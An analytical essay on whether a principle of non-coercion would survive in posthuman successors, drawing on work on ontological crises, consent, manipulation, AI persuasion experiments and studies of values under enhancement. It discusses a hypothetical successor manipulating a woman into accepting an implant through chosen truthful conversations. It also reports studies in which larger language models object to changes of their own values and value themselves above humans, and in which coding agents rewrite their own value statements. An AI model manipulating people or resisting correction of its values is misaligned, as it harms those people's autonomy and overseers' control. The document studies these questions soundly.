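De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, asks how a machine's goal could survive a change in its model of the world. He imagines a machine that uses classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If someone replaces its physics with quantum mechanics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new model may not mention them. Its designers could avoid the problem by giving it a goal about its own sensor readings, which keep the same meaning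 when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the readings are only a proxy for what the designers want. For example, a successor whose only goal was never to hear a refusal could achieve it by switching off its microphones.

His own method translates the goal from the old model to the new one. Each model has a finite number of hidden states. For every action x, a table Tˣ gives the probability of moving from one state to another, and a table A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. De Blanc looks for a map φ that turns each new state into a set of probabilities over old states. If U gives the value of each old state, a new state is worth the average value of the old states it maps to:

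U₁(new) = Σ φ(old | new) × U(old)

To find φ, he also looks for a map in the other direction, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it may not be a true inverse. An agent can predict the result of an action directly in its new model. It can also translate its present state into the old model, predict the result there and translate the answer back. With good maps the two predictions nearly agree, and the same holds if it starts from the old model. The models should also predict similar sensor readings. De Blanc measures disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. With the sensor terms as his text describes them, he chooses the two maps that minimise

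Σₓ [D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

where 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

He tried this on a robot that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best map from ten runs of his program was:

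| New square | Old square it maps to |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The old goal gave the fourth square a value of 1 and the others 0. Translated, it gives the fifth square 1 and the others 0, so the robot still walks to the right end, as most people would expect. If its goal had instead been to stand on the second square, the new second square would be worth 1 and the new middle square about 0.5. The robot could then half meet a goal that it used to either meet or miss, by standing on a square the old model did not contain. If "person" were translated in a similar way, some new kind of mind might count as half a person, and a rule that nobody may coerce a person does not settle whether anyone may coerce that mind.

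De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It covers only models with finitely many states and takes too much computation for large ones. He leaves open what to do when an agent's sensors or motors change, which is a serious gap here because many transhumanists want new senses. The corridor is also an easy case. *Ontological Crises* (2018), a blog post, criticises writers for usually choosing examples with a fairly obvious right answer.

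The method also matches things only by how they behave, not by their labels, which could be bad for humans. An ordinary person's model of the world separates objects such as kettles, which she can predict, from people such as neighbours, whom she has to ask. A successor that could predict humans as easily as she predicts her kettle might find that humans now best matched what it used to call objects.

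### Wei Dai on the same problem in people

Wei Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) describes a robot that collects loose change around its owner's house. The robot's model represents the house as everyday objects until a prankster upgrades the model to particle physics. The robot then crashes because its goal refers to coins and the new model contains only particles.

Dai thinks that people are in a similar position without noticing. Their everyday model divides the world into themselves, other people and "Dumb Matter", and treats pain almost as a label attached to a person. None of these is basic in physics. People cope by keeping the everyday model and consulting physics when it is useful, and this usually works. One reader of the post remarked that he had no trouble eating apples after learning that they are made of atoms. But Dai doubts that this habit can survive in a world where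 people have vast numbers of copies or merge into group minds without clear boundaries. By contrast, Dai does not think that loss of faith is a severe crisis, because it removes one item from a world that otherwise stays the same.

Dai takes seriously the possibility that no principled translation of human values exists. Another reader thought the difficulty was that too many exist. Countless new goals would have the robot pick up coins in an ordinary house but would differ about everything else. This seems to describe the problem with non-coercion better, because many definitions of "person" include every human alive today but differ on whether copies count.

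De Blanc's example is mildly reassuring for unenhanced humans. When he translated the robot's old squares into the new model and back, the two ends of the corridor, which the robot's sensors could recognise, came back unchanged, but each middle square came back as itself with a probability of only about 85%. An unenhanced adult is also a clear case of a person, so successors that disagreed about whether copies are persons might still agree that she is one. They might not agree on what they could do to her, though, because "consent" and "threat" would have changed as well.

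### Minds that copy, merge and edit themselves

A hypothetical upload called Lena makes 1,000 copies of herself for a day's work and agrees beforehand that 999 of them will be deleted in the evening. When the time comes, several of them object. If each running copy is a person, deleting those copies is about the worst coercion possible. If the person is the pattern they all share, Lena consented that morning, and the objections are no more than her complaints about an arrangement she made herself.

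Kulveit (2025) argues in *Do Not Tile the Lightcone with Your Confused Ontology* that digital minds need not identify with a single running instance, and that people may be teaching them to do so by shaping them in the human image. He may well be right about digital minds. But a successor that thought of everyone this way could conclude that a man loses nothing if it scans his brain while he sleeps and then disposes of the original, even though he has only one instance and would have refused.

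Merging minds makes it unclear who has to consent. If one upload has refused an alteration, another has accepted it, and the two then merge, the principle doesn't determine whose decision binds the merged mind. Coercion inside a merged mind can also look like self-control. A man who makes himself go to the dentist coerces nobody, and a successor that had absorbed many people could claim that it was likewise only controlling itself when it overrode their wishes. The principle would then protect those people only until they merged, so their consent to merging would need far stronger safeguards than consent to surgery has now.

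A successor might also think it no longer needed to ask for consent if it could predict the answer. Suppose it gives implants to a million people without asking, because it expects them all to accept, and its predictions are right 99.9% of the time. It would operate on 1,000 people who would have refused. It would wrong the others too, because people who would consent if asked have not yet done so, just as a woman who would accept a marriage proposal is not engaged before anyone proposes.

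A mind that makes a backup every hour loses at most an hour of experience if someone destroys its body, so such minds might come to regard a death threat as only mildly rude. An unenhanced human would take the same threat far more seriously.

### A successor that never makes a threat

Marta has refused a neural implant for years, and a post-human successor wants her to have one. The successor can predict how every sentence will affect her. Without ever threatening or touching her, it works through a million possible truthful conversations, then has the one that ends with her asking for the implant.

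On a threat-based account of coercion such as Nozick's, the successor did not coerce Marta, because it never threatened to make her worse off if she refused. That would be true even if it had lied to her. A successor that understood the principle this way could persuade a whole country to get implants and sincerely report that it had respected everyone's freedom.

An account that also forbids manipulation has to define it. The philosopher Robert Noggle holds, roughly, that you manipulate someone by trying to make her beliefs, desires or emotions depart from what you think they should be. Under this definition, a successor that sincerely thought Marta ought to want an implant would not be manipulating her by persuading her to want one. A stricter test depends on why she changed her mind. If the successor had wanted her to keep refusing, it would have told her different true things, and she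 would have kept refusing. Her answer depends on what the successor wants and hardly at all on whether the implant is good for her. By this test the successor manipulated her, and the test seems right. Teachers and doctors also choose their words for effect, but they cannot choose the result in advance, and their pupils and patients often respond in ways they did not expect.

The successor would find the stricter test hard to pass even if it tried, because it also knows what would happen if it said nothing. Suppose Marta accepts in 300,000 of the million conversations. By choosing a conversation for its result, the successor can make her acceptance either certain or impossible. It could instead pick one at random, which would give her a 30% chance of accepting regardless of what the successor prefers, or leave the subject to a human adviser. Either option would require it to stop using an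 ability it has, which a ban on threats alone would not require.

Philip Pettit's theory in *Republicanism* (1997) implies that Marta was unfree before the conversation began. Pettit holds that one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices as it pleases, without having to consider the other's interests and opinions. A slave with a kindly master may never receive an unwelcome order, but she lives as she likes only because he lets her. Pettit counts manipulation as interference, along with force and threats. A successor that could talk Marta into anything would therefore dominate her even if it never spoke to her.

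His view covers a case that the others miss. Suppose the successor never mentions implants, but Marta notices that it seems pleased with people who have them. It controls the electricity for her ovens, so she gets an implant to be on the safe side. Nobody has threatened or manipulated her, but the successor's power has led her to give up something she wanted to keep.

Matthew Kramer objects to this kind of theory with the example of a gentle giant who is far stronger and cleverer than his neighbours but has no wish to rule them and goes to live alone in the hills. Kramer thinks it is misleading to say the giant makes them less free if he will almost certainly leave them alone. That seems fair as long as the neighbours can be sure of his character. Marta cannot be sure of the successor's character, because it understands her far better than she understands it.

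Pettit's view requires much more than transhumanists usually mean by non-coercion. A powerful being can obey a ban on coercion by restraining itself, but to stop dominating people it would have to accept a check it could not remove, such as a court able to overrule it or an equally powerful rival.

### What persuasion experiments found in 2026

Nobody has built a system that can do what Marta's successor does, but current ones already change people's minds more effectively than skilled humans, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments comprising 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without knowing which, and rated it again. The conversations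 lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The points below are on the 100-point scale.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
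| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The AI still led by 4.1 points afterwards. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on which group the human belonged to.

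The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. The number of claims predicted the change in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a partner's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had made things up. A rule that successors may persuade people only with true statements would therefore need someone other than the listener to enforce it.

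In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, they gave 21.3 pence more after talking to an AI and 6.6 pence more after talking to a professional canvasser.

Most of this effect had worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on new donations. This fading is reassuring for political opinions but less so for Marta, who has to want the implant only until the operation is over. However, brain surgery is much more to agree to than a policy proposal or a gift of a few pence, and the participants were volunteers talking to strangers. A speed limit on what successors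 may say to humans would have removed the advantage these systems had, but it would do little against a successor that knew exactly which 50 words to use.

### Leaving the translation to wiser selves

If designers cannot say what "consent" should mean to a successor, they could tell it how to find out. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposes an AI that would first work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and then act where those wishes agreed. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's volition is for box B, even though Fred has decided on box A.

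In harder cases, the AI goes further beyond what a person now says. Yudkowsky calls this gap distance. It is short if the person would agree as soon as someone explained the conclusion, and long if they would find it incomprehensible. He calls a volition muddled if it contradicts itself, and uses "spread" for cases where nobody can predict which way it would go. If there is too much muddle or spread, the AI should stop and call a programmer instead of guessing.

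Yudkowsky prefers extrapolation to giving an AI a short list of principles because he thinks human psychology has hundreds of drives, and that an AI given ten of them would sacrifice the rest, perhaps by keeping people safe at the cost of their liberty. A machine that had only the principle of non-coercion might let an unconscious man drown because he had not agreed to a rescue. Extrapolation also helps when concepts change. The extrapolated people would know about uploads and group minds and still care about what humans care about, so they could decide what counts as a person.

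But they might not decide in favour of non-coercion. Yudkowsky says that humans should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily accept, and that if the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", though he thinks different precautions apply to an AI. He also expects most people's extrapolated wishes to allow some effects on others without their consent, because otherwise nobody could make sure that infants grew up into human adults. He mentions that everyone might be uploaded "whether they like it or not" as one thing about a good future that might horrify people today.

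Yudkowsky suggested that the AI should listen more carefully for "no" than for "yes". If 950 people in a town of 1,000 mildly wanted everyone to have an implant and 50 strongly refused, an AI that multiplied numbers by strength of feeling would side with the 50 only if they cared more than 950 / 50 = 19 times as much. If each "no" counted five times, the threshold would fall to 3.8 times as much. Yudkowsky gave no such weights, and before he finished the essay he demoted this rule from part of the starting design to something that humanity's volition might later choose. People who refused enhancement would therefore have no guarantee that the protection would last.

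### Principles abstract enough to last

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had raised a difficulty for this approach three months earlier. An AI that asks what wiser humans would want needs a standard of wisdom, and somebody has to supply it. Goertzel (2004), in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, also doubts that complicated human moral feelings could survive in a mind that kept rewriting itself. He doesn't expect a specific rule such as "Don't kill humans" to survive either. He thinks more abstract principles have a better chance, especially if they are attractors, patterns into which many different systems tend to settle. He offers this as a strong feeling and says it needs testing on simple self-modifying AIs.

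Goertzel's preferred principle is to maximise happiness, growth and choice, where growth means an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. If happiness were the only goal, a universe of endless pleasure without thought could achieve it. A successor that valued only happiness and growth could still painlessly kill unproductive minds and replace them with better ones. If it also valued choice, it would have a reason to help those minds instead.

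But choice is only one of Goertzel's three values, alongside happiness and growth, and he says it is not absolute. Where two beings' wills conflict, he sides with the one whose choice would produce more happiness and growth. If forcing an implant on Marta reduced choice by 30 units but increased happiness by 20 and growth by 40, weighting the three equally would give a net gain of 30, so she would get the implant. He considered a version much closer to non-coercion, which puts choice first and uses the other two values only to settle conflicts. He judged it inferior because people could then choose to stay unhappy and stagnant forever.

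Making the concept of choice more abstract also removes the details that make choice worth protecting. A successor might reasonably measure choice by the number of options a person has. The implant would give Marta thousands of new options, so forcing it on her would count as increasing her choice. The successor would still use the word "choice", but its concept would no longer include the right to refuse.

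In De Blanc's corridor, the robot's goal survived because the robot could recognise the right-hand end in both models, which suggests that abstraction may not be what makes a goal last. A rule such as "never open a person's skull after she has said no" might likewise need very little translation as long as people still had skulls and could say no. The rule is crude and would not stop the successor's conversation with Marta, but it would be clear when a successor had broken it.

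### Judging posthumans in advance

Any attempt to carry values across assumes that people can say something useful now about minds very different from their own, which the philosopher David Roden doubts. He defines posthumans as beings that originated in human technological society but now act outside it, and he calls the break a disconnection. In *The disconnection thesis*, he argues that nobody can specify beforehand what such beings would be like, so people could evaluate the posthuman condition only by seeing posthumans emerge. Roden (2011) adds that nobody could predict a disconnection without running simulations so powerful that they might bring one about. He does not claim that posthumans would be incomprehensible in principle. Since they might come from our own technology, he thinks we have an interest in understanding them, and therefore in making or becoming them.

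Some philosophers share Roden's doubts without accepting his conclusion. *Evaluating the Posthuman Future* (Holm, 2016) finds it "close to impossible" to assess whether such a future would be desirable. Vaccari, in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, argues that unknowns cannot be reasons, so people who cannot imagine posthuman life have no grounds for calling it better. A review of Roden's 2014 book, *Posthuman Life*, suggests that people would probably recognise dangerous technologies too late to stop them. Roden's last step, from an interest in understanding posthumans to a reason to create them, does seem too quick, since someone who lives near a volcano has an interest in understanding eruptions but does not thereby have a reason to cause one.

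Bostrom answers, in a passage Vaccari quotes, that people can already make out "some of the nearer shores of posthumanity". A woman who lived to 150 with an excellent memory would presumably still mean what we do by "threat". This is some reason to think the first successors would share our concepts, but little reason to think the beings they might turn into would.

L. A. Paul raises a related problem about individual decisions in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach you something you could not have learned in any other way, and also change what you care about. She imagines that you can become a vampire, and that all your friends have done it and love it. You cannot know beforehand what it would be like for you, and afterwards you will judge it by a vampire's preferences. Paul concludes that you cannot choose rationally in the usual way, by comparing what the two lives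 would be like, although you could choose to find out. A transhumanist deciding whether to become posthuman seems to be in the same position.

One reply is that people can rely on reports from those who have already changed, as they do when deciding whether to have children. But the first posthuman would have nobody to ask, and later ones might wonder whether earlier posthumans were happy only because the change had made them so. Richard Pettigrew offers another reply in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), that a person can give some weight to the values of each of her past, present and future selves. A transhumanist who did this would have to decide how much weight to give the values of a future self who might approve of coercion, and could reasonably give them very little.

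Paul's argument is about what a new life is like from the inside, and Roden's is about whether anyone can evaluate it beforehand. Non-coercion is about how a posthuman treats others, which they can often see for themselves without knowing what it is like to be posthuman. People could therefore allow enhancement in small steps and watch how the enhanced treat anyone who refuses. This safeguard would work much better against force than against persuasion. If a posthuman overcame refusals the way the successor overcame Marta's, observers would see only people changing their minds, and the posthuman could persuade the observers too.

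## What happens to values when minds are altered or become more able

No posthumans exist yet, so nobody can observe how they would treat people who refuse enhancement. Weaker evidence comes from existing cases. People differ in intelligence, some take drugs that affect moral feelings, and surgeons implant electrodes in some patients' brains. AI companies also keep replacing their language models with more capable ones. Researchers have studied values in all these cases, although none of them was studying non-coercion.

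### Intelligence and liberal attitudes

If better reasoning leads people to respect one another's choices, more intelligent people should tend to be more liberal. *Bright Children Become Enlightened Adults* (Deary, Batty and Gale, 2008) found this pattern in a sample of 7,070 people born in Britain in 1970, who took intelligence tests at age 10 and answered questions about their attitudes at 30. Those who had scored higher as children were more likely to oppose racism, support working women, hold socially liberal views and trust the democratic system. Deary and colleagues call the association strong. Educational qualifications accounted for part of it, but occupational class accounted for none.

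The participants' views at 30 cannot have raised their test scores at 10. But intelligent children often have well-educated parents, who may pass on both their abilities and their politics. The association could therefore exist even if intelligence had no effect on anyone's views.

Comparing children who grew up in the same home removes much of this problem. *Predicting political beliefs with polygenic scores for cognitive performance and educational attainment* (Edwards, Giannelis and colleagues, 2024) did so with more than 300 American families, some biological and some adoptive. The children took IQ tests at about 15 and answered political questions in their early thirties. In the whole sample, which included parents, people whose IQ was one standard deviation (15 points) higher were on average 0.35 standard deviations further left on a combined political scale. Between siblings the difference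 was 0.26, and the more intelligent sibling was also 0.35 standard deviations less authoritarian. The results for authoritarianism and social liberalism held up when Edwards and colleagues adjusted for education and income.

An effect of this size allows many exceptions. Suppose one person's IQ is 15 points higher than another's, and everything else that affects their authoritarianism varies independently. The person with the higher IQ would still be the more authoritarian one in about 40% of such pairs.

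Edwards and colleagues also used polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants. Siblings inherit their parents' variants at random, so upbringing cannot explain the genetic differences between them. This method gave a much larger estimate, with each extra standard deviation of IQ lowering authoritarianism by 0.67 standard deviations. Edwards and colleagues suspect that this is too high. For the combined scale, the method had only a 40% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.3, and a test that weak tends to detect an effect only when chance inflates the estimate. Edwards also told PsyPost, a psychology news site, that the variants might affect political beliefs in ways that don't involve intelligence. Family circumstances can distort genetic evidence too. *Comparing Within- and Between-Family Polygenic Score Prediction* reports that polygenic scores predicted IQ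 48% less well within families than between them.

The sibling comparison is probably the best psychological evidence for the view that better reasoning leads to non-coercion. Some of the questions come close to the principle. On the social liberalism scale, participants said whether marijuana should be legal, which is partly a question about what adults may do to their own bodies. On the authoritarianism scale, they said whether obedience is among the most important virtues for a child to learn. But these are mostly opinions about how people of roughly similar ability should live together. Someone can want to legalise marijuana for competent adults and still think, as Wikler does, that much less able people may need guardians.

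### Intelligence and self-interest

Most people lose very little by thinking that marijuana should be legal, whereas higher taxes might cost them a lot. *Class background influences whether genetic predisposition for intelligence drives you left* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study of both kinds of opinion by the political scientist Rafael Ahlskog. He studied fraternal twins born in Sweden between 1943 and 1958, comparing each twin with the other on a polygenic score for cognitive performance and on answers to more than 30 policy questions, 12 of them economic. He also measured how well off their parents had been compared with other adults in the same parish.

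In poorer families, the twin with the higher polygenic score was further left on economics, while in richer families that twin was further right. These effects offset each other, so on average a higher score had practically no effect on the twins' economic views. Ahlskog's explanation is that modern taxes and benefits are complicated, and intelligence helps people work out which policies suit their class. On social questions such as immigration, criminal justice and animal rights, where the twins' class gave them no obvious stake, a higher score went with less conservative views in both rich and poor families.

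If a successor would lose nothing by leaving unenhanced humans alone, the social results suggest that greater intelligence might make it more tolerant. If it wanted their land or energy, its decision would be more like one about taxes, and greater intelligence might mainly help it see what it could gain. The study therefore supports both the convergence view and the view that incentives would decide how successors act, but it better supports the second in the cases where unenhanced humans would most need protection.

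The economic result also has a more hopeful reading. The pattern remained when Ahlskog adjusted for the twins' own income and education as adults, which suggests they had kept the loyalties of the class they grew up in rather than responding to what would benefit them financially now. An enhanced woman with unenhanced parents and friends might likewise keep taking their side after she stopped sharing their interests, though a machine would have no such childhood. Both readings depend on a noisy genetic measure and on one generation of Swedes, who grew up when class dominated politics.

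### Cooperation in repeated games

Giving an opinion in a survey requires no sacrifice, so it is useful to know what people do when they can profit at someone else's expense. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, tested this with 792 participants, most of them students at a British university. In the main experiment, participants took an intelligence test and came back two days later to play a prisoner's dilemma in a group of people with similar scores. The researchers did not tell them how the groups were formed. Two players who both cooperated earned 48 points each, and two who both defected earned 25. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the other player 12. After each round there was a 75% chance of another round with the same partner. When a game ended, players got a new partner.

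The high-scoring and low-scoring groups cooperated at similar rates in the first few games. Cooperation then rose to between 80% and 90% in the high-scoring groups and stayed at about 40% in the low-scoring ones. Much of the gap came from players in the low-scoring groups who defected just after both sides had cooperated, gaining 2 points immediately and losing far more later. High-scoring players punished defectors at least as reliably as low-scoring players did, and were no more likely to say they cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice.

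Their advantage depended heavily on repetition. When Proto and colleagues lowered the chance of another round to 50%, cooperation was low in both kinds of group, except in one high-scoring session. The payoffs help to explain this. Compare a player who cooperates until her partner defects with one who always defects. Suppose that her partner follows the first strategy with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, and that δ is the chance of another round. Cooperating pays if

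p × (25δ − 2) / (1 − δ) > (1 − p) × 13

The left side is what she gains by cooperating with a cooperator, and 13 is what she loses by trusting a defector once. With δ at 75%, she does better by cooperating if she thinks there is at least a 16% chance that her partner is a cooperator. With δ at 50%, she must think the chance is at least 38%. If there will certainly be only one round, she never does better by cooperating, whatever she thinks of her partner.

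The experiment supports the incentives view more than moral convergence. More intelligent players were better at seeing that cooperation was profitable and at sticking to it, but when it was less profitable, they did not cooperate much more than others. Groups of more agreeable or more conscientious players differed from other groups at first, but the difference faded with experience.

When the researchers mixed people of different ability, the weaker players did better. High and low scorers both cooperated more, and their earnings converged towards the end, so the more intelligent players do not seem to have exploited the others. But a low scorer could always punish a high scorer by defecting, whereas unenhanced humans could not punish a successor that no longer needed anything from them in this way.

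A successor would also know that it was dealing with less able partners. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, studied what happens when players learn about each other's intelligence. In the prisoner's dilemma, this information reduced cooperation, because more intelligent players trusted less able partners less. In a version of the battle of the sexes, a game in which both players want to coordinate but each prefers a different outcome, the more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they preferred. The stakes were small and the differences in ability were only those found among participants in a laboratory, but knowing that they were the more able party still made people less cooperative. This is a bad sign for humans who would have to deal with something far more able.

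### Drugs that affect aversion to harm

Comparing people shows what correlates with intelligence, but drug experiments come closer to showing what would happen to one person's values if someone altered her brain. For *Serotonin Selectively Influences Moral Judgment and Behavior through Effects on Harm Aversion* (2010), Molly Crockett and colleagues gave healthy volunteers citalopram, an antidepressant that raises serotonin levels, and on other occasions a placebo or a drug that acts on a different chemical system. After citalopram, the volunteers were more likely to say it was wrong to kill one innocent person to save several, when the killing was direct and vivid. They were also less willing to reject unfair offers in a bargaining game, where a rejection cost the other player money.

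The successor that could end suffering by treating 50 people against their will might be less willing to use force after a change like the one citalopram produced, if it had something like a human aversion to hurting people directly. But citalopram also made people less willing to punish unfair treatment. A drug of this kind might therefore make rulers gentler, but it might also make their subjects more submissive if they took it.

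Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, used real electric shocks instead of imagined killings. Volunteers chose between more money with more shocks and less money with fewer. They always received the money, but sometimes an anonymous stranger received the shocks. Volunteers given a placebo gave up about 44p per shock to spare the stranger and 35p to spare themselves. Those given citalopram gave up about 73p and 60p. Those given levodopa, which increases dopamine, gave up about as much to spare the stranger as to spare themselves.

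A single dose changed how much weight these people gave to a reason they already recognised for not hurting strangers. This fits Heylighen's picture of evolved minds, in which values can gain or lose influence without disappearing. The change was limited, though, because the drug left people recognisably moral and its effect wore off. *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* describes a possible mechanism, in which serotonin helps people hold back from actions they expect to have unpleasant consequences. If that is right, the drug may have affected their hesitation more than their beliefs about what they owed others.

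Critics of moral enhancement have relied heavily on the 2010 results. John Harris and Sarah Chan worry that people with a stronger aversion to causing harm would fail to stop attackers. They cite Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who overpowered a terrorist on Flight 253 while others stayed in their seats. *Normal Human Variation* answers that the evidence about citalopram came from hypothetical dilemmas in which the victim was innocent and people often disagreed about the right answer. It adds that the other passengers were afraid and did not think it would be wrong to tackle the terrorist. This is a fair answer, and the same limits apply to using these results to predict how successors would behave. The shock experiment involved real harm, but it had the same lead researcher and did not test whether people would override a refusal for someone's own good.

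### Psychedelics and beliefs about reality

A drug might also change values indirectly, by altering the beliefs about the world that those values depend on. In *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs* (2021), Timmermann and colleagues surveyed people online before and after they took a psychedelic. On average, people moved away from physicalism, the view that reality is fundamentally physical. They moved towards panpsychism, the view that mind is present throughout nature, and towards fatalism. The shift towards fatalism faded, but the others lasted at least six months. A separate clinical trial gave similar results.

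Such changes could affect non-coercion in opposite ways. A successor that came to believe that everything has a mind might extend the principle to more beings. One that became a fatalist might think refusals mattered less, because nobody could have chosen otherwise. The study did not cover how people treated one another, so it provides no evidence for either outcome.

Survey evidence of changed beliefs also has weaknesses. People who sign up for a psychedelic ceremony often hope it will change how they see the world, and a survey cannot separate the drug's effects from those of the hope, the setting and the company. Timmermann and colleagues note that people often hold metaphysical beliefs without being fully aware of them, and that intense experiences can make them explicit. Some participants may therefore have discovered what they already thought, which is how Bostrom suggests people might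 discover posthuman values.

Later research has weakened the finding further. A commentary on Sjöstedt-Hughes's *On the need for metaphysics in psychedelic therapy and research* summarises two studies by Nayak and colleagues. In the first, a single psychedelic experience was associated with increases in several kinds of non-physicalist belief. The second, which was more recent and followed people over time, found little or no change. Sjöstedt-Hughes's article also raises a problem with the questions. Some philosophers regard panpsychism as a form of physicalism, so a questionnaire that treats the two as opposites could record a change of belief in someone who had merely accepted both.

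*Endorsement of metaphysical idealism mediates a link between past use of psychedelics and wellbeing* looked at people who had already taken psychedelics, so it cannot show whether the drugs produced idealist beliefs or people with those beliefs were more drawn to the drugs. The paper describes research on such changes in belief as scarce. Drugs may sometimes change people's fundamental picture of the world, but researchers have not established how often this happens or whether it changes what people value.

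### Electrodes and personality

Deep brain stimulation is the closest existing procedure to a neural implant that changes motives. Surgeons place electrodes in the brain and connect them to a device that delivers electrical pulses, usually to treat Parkinson's disease. In 2004 Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a Dutch patient whose tremors and stiffness improved greatly. But he also became manic and ran up large debts, and no drug or device setting restored both his movement and his judgment. With the device off, he understood his situation but could not get out of bed. His doctors turned it off so that he could decide whether to keep using it while he was competent, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital.

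In another Dutch case, a man receiving treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder developed a passion for Johnny Cash's songs, which faded whenever the device was off. Neither man had acquired his new desires through reasoning. Such cases challenge the idea that minds keep their starting values, at least for minds that cannot inspect an alteration before accepting it. The first patient's doctors could turn off his device and ask him what he wanted in his unaltered state, but nobody could do this with a successor that had outgrown its makers' control.

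Researchers dispute how common such changes are. Frederic Gilbert, John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen reviewed more than 1,500 articles for *Deflating the "DBS Causes Personality Changes" Bubble* (2018). They found that philosophers often cited changes to patients' personality, identity or autonomy as an established effect of deep brain stimulation, though very few original studies had measured them. They concluded that much of the debate was based on speculation.

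Their criticism of the philosophers seems right. But if few researchers have measured such changes, the lack of evidence doesn't show that the changes are rare either. Even in a careful study, it would be hard to tell which changes the electrodes caused. Parkinson's disease can itself affect personality, patients usually change their medication after surgery, and a man who can suddenly walk again may behave differently because he can. The individual cases show that stimulation can alter what a person wants, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens, and none of the patients became more intelligent.

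### Language models as they grow more capable

AI systems differ in ability far more than people do, and researchers can question them thousands of times. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, then checked whether the choices were consistent or circular, like those of Omohundro's traveller between three cities. The preferences were surprisingly coherent, and more so in larger models. Omohundro had predicted that capable minds would remove inconsistencies by modifying themselves, but these models became more consistent as a by-product of training.

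Mazeika and colleagues also asked models about futures in which the models' own values had changed. Larger models objected more strongly to large changes. This resembles goal preservation, but objecting to a hypothetical future is much weaker than trying to prevent it, and does not give a model the ability to resist. The researchers retrained a model so that its choices moved towards those of a simulated citizens' assembly, and the model had no means of refusing.

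The models' preferences were coherent but not always good. In some comparisons, Mazeika and colleagues found that models valued themselves above humans and were hostile to the interests of particular individuals. This supports the idea that greater ability makes a mind's existing values more coherent, and counts somewhat against the idea that it corrects them. The evidence is limited because the models chose between short written descriptions, and those choices may not predict how they act. The larger models had also often been trained differently from the smaller ones, so size may not explain the difference between them.

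In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) gave a language model a program to improve over 15 sessions, each starting from the code saved in the previous one. At the start of every session, the model read a short statement of values. They told it to prefer bold changes in one version (openness) and to reuse proven approaches in the opposite version (conservation). Two other versions stressed achievement (self-enhancement) and concern for others (self-transcendence). They tested each version in ten runs on each of six programming tasks.

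The statements affected both how well the agents scored and what kinds of program they wrote. In the pooled results, a randomly chosen openness run scored better than a randomly chosen conservation run about 79% of the time. In the game 2048, the values made much more difference when agents could redesign the whole program (a gap of 1.81 standard deviations between the best and worst average scores) than when they could only adjust its settings (0.70). If this applies more widely, a successor's values would matter most where it had the greatest freedom to act, which is a point against relying on incentives alone.

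In the main experiments the software restored the original statement before each session. On one task, a programming contest problem, Liang and colleagues instead let the agents rewrite their statements and carry the new versions forward. The average scores were as follows:

| Values at the start | Statement fixed | Agent could rewrite it |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| Self-transcendence | 559,474 | 548,128 |
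| None | 550,220 | 552,375 |
| Irrelevant text of similar length | 549,616 | 542,313 |
| Self-enhancement | 546,739 | 540,794 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |

The gap between the highest and lowest averages fell from 60,383 to 20,391. The revised statements grew to several times their original length, and most became highly specific to the task. The agents revised their stated values to suit their work, which looks more like the slow drift of someone who keeps choosing useful upgrades than like Gandhi guarding his pacifism.

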